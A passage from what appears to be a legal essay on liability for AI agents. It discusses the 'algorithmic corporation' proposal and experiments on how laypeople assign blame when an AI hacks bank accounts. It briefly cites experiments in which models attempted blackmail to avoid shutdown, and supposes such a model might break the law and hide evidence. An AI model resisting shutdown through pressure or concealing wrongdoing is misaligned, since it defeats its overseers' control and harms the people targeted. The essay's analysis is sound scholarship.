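A minority of scholars think that holding people liable will not be enough. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law must connect each act by an AI to a human, which they call "thin" identity. They also want the law to identify AI agents as separate actors with stable goals, which they call "thick" identity, so that it can reward and punish the agents directly.

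Their reason is that human owners cannot check everything an agent does, but the agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If harmful conduct means losing those resources, a competent agent will avoid that conduct, whether or not it is conscious or cares about the law.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and an AI manager could give other systems limited permission to use the certificate. Managers would have to choose those systems carefully, since a bad choice could cost the A-corp its money.

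If the user's system had been an A-corp, the customer would sue the A-corp, which would pay from its own assets. The human owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the theft. For a case like hers, the plan looks weakest in requiring her to prove that the A-corp was responsible. Arbel and colleagues say that without the certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". A shop can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate, but a theft victim has no chance to refuse, and a system that is stealing passwords has no reason to present its certificate.

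Mukherjee and Chang cite critics of AI personhood who also fear a "legal black hole", an entity that absorbs human responsibility but has no assets to pay claims. Compulsory insurance would reduce this danger, and some supporters of limited liability for AI would require it. The A-corp would at least have its own assets, but its owners would decide how much to contribute.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the threat of losing money would change an AI agent's behavior. Desai and Riedl say that lawsuits and lost pay have no effect on a program. Arbel and colleagues expect competent agents to respond to such threats, and point to experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those experiments suggest that a model may act to protect itself, but they don't show that it would obey the law to protect a company's money. A model willing to blackmail someone might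 instead break the law and hide the evidence.

### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado's experiments are useful because a jury may decide who caused the harm, and jurors bring their own ideas about causation. British and American adults recruited online read a short story about the bank hacking and rated each party from 0 to 100 for causation, blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings were separate, so a participant could give everyone a high score.

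In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to generate money and that the system had chosen to hack bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. The effect size, calculated as the average gap between each person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, was 0.78, just below the conventional benchmark of 0.8 for a large effect.

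The second study recruited 159 people and varied how much the user had decided. Each participant read one of three versions.

| Who decided what | AI, causation | User, causation | AI, blame | User, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

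The effect sizes for causation were 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58. Participants considered the user the main cause when he had specified the hacking, even though the AI carried it out, and considered the AI the main cause when he had not. It made no significant difference whether the user had set the general goal or the AI had chosen that as well.

Carro and Lagnado interpret the results partly as an effect of autonomy. That may be right, but the user ordered a crime in the first version and made an innocent request in the second, while the AI also became more autonomous, so comparing these versions cannot separate the two effects. Between the second and third versions, the AI became more autonomous while the user stayed innocent, and the scores barely changed. This suggests that participants cared at least as much about who had chosen the wrongdoing as about how independent the AI was.

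A third study, with 160 people, reversed the roles so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. A human who obeyed an order to hack scored 84 for causation, compared with 62 for an AI that obeyed the same order. People apparently expect a human to refuse. The Second Circuit drew a similar distinction in *Cablevision* between a copy shop's employee and a machine that obeys automatically.

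The fourth study, again with 160 participants, added the developer. When the user had made an innocent request and the developer had skipped its security tests, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. Ratings of the user fell significantly, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants therefore still blamed the AI, which cannot pay compensation, when they also blamed a company.

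The participants were responding to a short story on a screen, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days and receive instructions from a judge. Even so, the participants' answers provide a better argument for AB 316 than its supporters gave. No defendant had won by blaming an AI system, but many participants would have been receptive to that argument, which the statute stops lawyers from making openly.

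A defendant in California may still present evidence relevant to causation, and a lawyer can still choose how to describe the system. That description may affect how much people see the user as the cause. In the last study, 160 people read about an AI made of two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. After an innocent request, the user's average score for causation was 25, compared with 51 in the second study, where the story described a single system. The user made the same request in both stories, but the two groups were not perfectly comparable, since the later participants were nearly eight years older on average.
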